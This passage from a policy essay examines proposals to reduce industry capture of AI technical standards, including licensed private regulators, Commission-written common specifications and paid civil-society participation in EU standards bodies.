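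Mueller and Yoo also argue that private bodies can adapt faster. Within months of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training computation, which made the bill's threshold look outdated. But European standards take six years on average, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

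Mueller and Yoo's best suggestion is to require consensus within each group of stakeholders, which would give civil society a veto. Under the usual definition of consensus, a committee can overrule its civil society members if they make up 15 per cent of the participants, nearly everyone else agrees, and the committee has made a genuine effort to resolve their objections. Companies could capture the new arrangement by getting friendly consultants or academics counted as civil society. Industry would also have a veto, so it could block any standard it disliked.

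### Specialists for fast-moving questions

Roberts and Ziosi would divide the work by how settled a question is. Traditional standards bodies would handle established matters, such as how a company should organise its risk management. More agile groups would write the detailed specifications for new problems, such as how to test the latest models. These groups could include government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. AI standards need these separate specifications because the tests change so quickly, whereas a shipping container needs only a standard for its dimensions and strength.

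Under the proposal, the work would remain technical and few people would follow it. It could still reduce firms' advantage by giving the newest questions to people with enough expertise to argue with developers. A public institute with secure funding might do this well, but an industry consortium might not. Roberts and Ziosi include the developers' own Frontier Model Forum among the groups that already write standards-like documents, so companies could gain influence if standards bodies simply adopted a consortium's tests. Roberts and Ziosi see a similar risk in ISO's fast-track procedures, which involve less scrutiny.

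Their evidence comes from one case, bias in language models, and they don't claim that it represents every AI problem. The division is probably harder to apply to catastrophic risks. A committee could standardise the form of a safety report, but the report would be of little use without a good test, and how to test for these risks is still unsettled.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark want governments to create a market for regulation. It would work in four steps:

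1. The government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations develop ways to achieve it and apply for licences as regulators.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements and impose fines.
4. The government audits the regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

All the regulators would have to achieve the required outcome, so they would compete on cost and efficiency. For advanced models, Hadfield and Clark suggest starting with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses. A government panel would license testing companies that could show with high confidence that a model doesn't make it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to produce biological weapons.

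Under this approach, elected governments would instead decide how much safety to require and leave private specialists to decide how to achieve it. Public inattention might also favour developers less, because investors would have a reason to pay for expertise outside those companies. The government would have to watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand firms.

Developers could capture the regulators because the regulators would depend on them for income. Few companies build the most advanced models. If ten of them shared five regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it about half its revenue. Hadfield and Clark recognise that competition could fail if there are too few clients. They also cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about governments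 that rely on intermediaries without supervising them.

The outcome would also be hard to measure. A government can count car accidents, but it can't wait for a biological attack to learn that a regulator was careless. It would have to rely on the panel's judgment of what "high confidence" means, so who sits on the panel would matter as much as who sits on a standards committee does now.

### Standards written by the Commission

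Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have taken part in the work on AI standards and propose two tracks for European standards. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, private bodies would still write the standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The European Commission would oversee the drafting of standards where a company's interests conflict with other people's or the subject is politically contested, and would publish them as "common specifications" after a more open process.

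The proposal is aimed at the delegation of political choices to private bodies, and it would also weaken the advantage firms gain from closed drafting. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) earlier suggested using common specifications to address concerns about safety and fundamental rights that the standards miss. At a hearing reported by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum went further, arguing that an accountable body should develop all the standards the Commission requests to support EU policies.

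Article 41 of the EU AI Act treats common specifications as a fallback. The European Commission may write them if, for example, the available standards don't deal adequately with fundamental rights, but only if it also expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to use this power for AI, though it might issue guidance to cover the delay.

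Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency, is wary of wider use of common specifications. Its paper *Common Specifications* acknowledges that late standards leave companies with uncertainty and higher costs, but says the present system's rules keep standards legitimate and inclusive. JTC 21's record makes that claim about legitimacy and inclusiveness less persuasive for AI.

Commission officials would still need technical information, much of it from developers, perhaps in separate workshops like those for the EU's code. Companies could also lobby over which track a standard belongs on. For example, a standard on bias covers both how to calculate an error rate and how large a difference in error rates is acceptable, but a firm could present the whole standard as a matter of calculation.

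### Paid experts and open records

The remaining remedies would keep the standards bodies but change who can take part and what outsiders can see. *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, proposes free membership of national standards bodies for civil society groups. Each country would also choose a consumer organisation and pay it to take part. European public-interest groups would gain the right to chair technical committees, and the Commission could name additional groups that must have free access to a particular project.

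Paid experts directly reduce firms' advantage, because they can keep working on a dull standard after public interest fades. But whoever funds them could influence them. A government could choose an agreeable organisation or cut a critical one's grant, and the common industry-financed fund that ANEC and BEUC suggest would need strong protection from its donors. New participants can also slow the work. Roberts and Ziosi heard that some had reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed, so the money should pay for people who stay for the whole project.

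ANEC and BEUC would also prohibit harmonised standards from defining ethical values or interpreting fundamental rights. This would return some political choices to elected lawmakers, but only if lawmakers made them. If they left the law vague, each company would have to interpret it alone, which is the problem Just Security describes. Companies could also try to avoid the ban by arguing that a disputed choice is only a method of measurement.

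Publishing minutes and participants' interests would help a journalist, researcher or rival firm find the few clauses that deserve attention, so the public's inattention would do less harm, though most people still wouldn't read the standards. It would also make the threat of publicity more believable. Participants could respond by settling matters before the meeting, as American agencies and companies often do before the comment period. They could also hide an important change in hundreds of pages, so a short explanation of each major decision would be more useful than a complete transcript.

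The Commission's assessments of draft standards would be a good place to start. ANEC and BEUC report that the Commission's outside consultants approved fewer than a third of the drafts they assessed between 2016 and 2020, mainly because the others didn't fit EU law. They want a board with legal, technical and social expertise to replace the consultants and publish its reasons. The board could reject a draft if one company had too much influence over it. That would help only if the board could see who took part in the drafting. Companies would also have a strong interest in who sat on the board.

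According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC still wants a permanent assessment body inside the Commission and warns that faster procedures must not make the system less inclusive or transparent. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, strengthen the duty to include civil society, and add transparency requirements. It would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source software groups to benefit significantly. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on the text.
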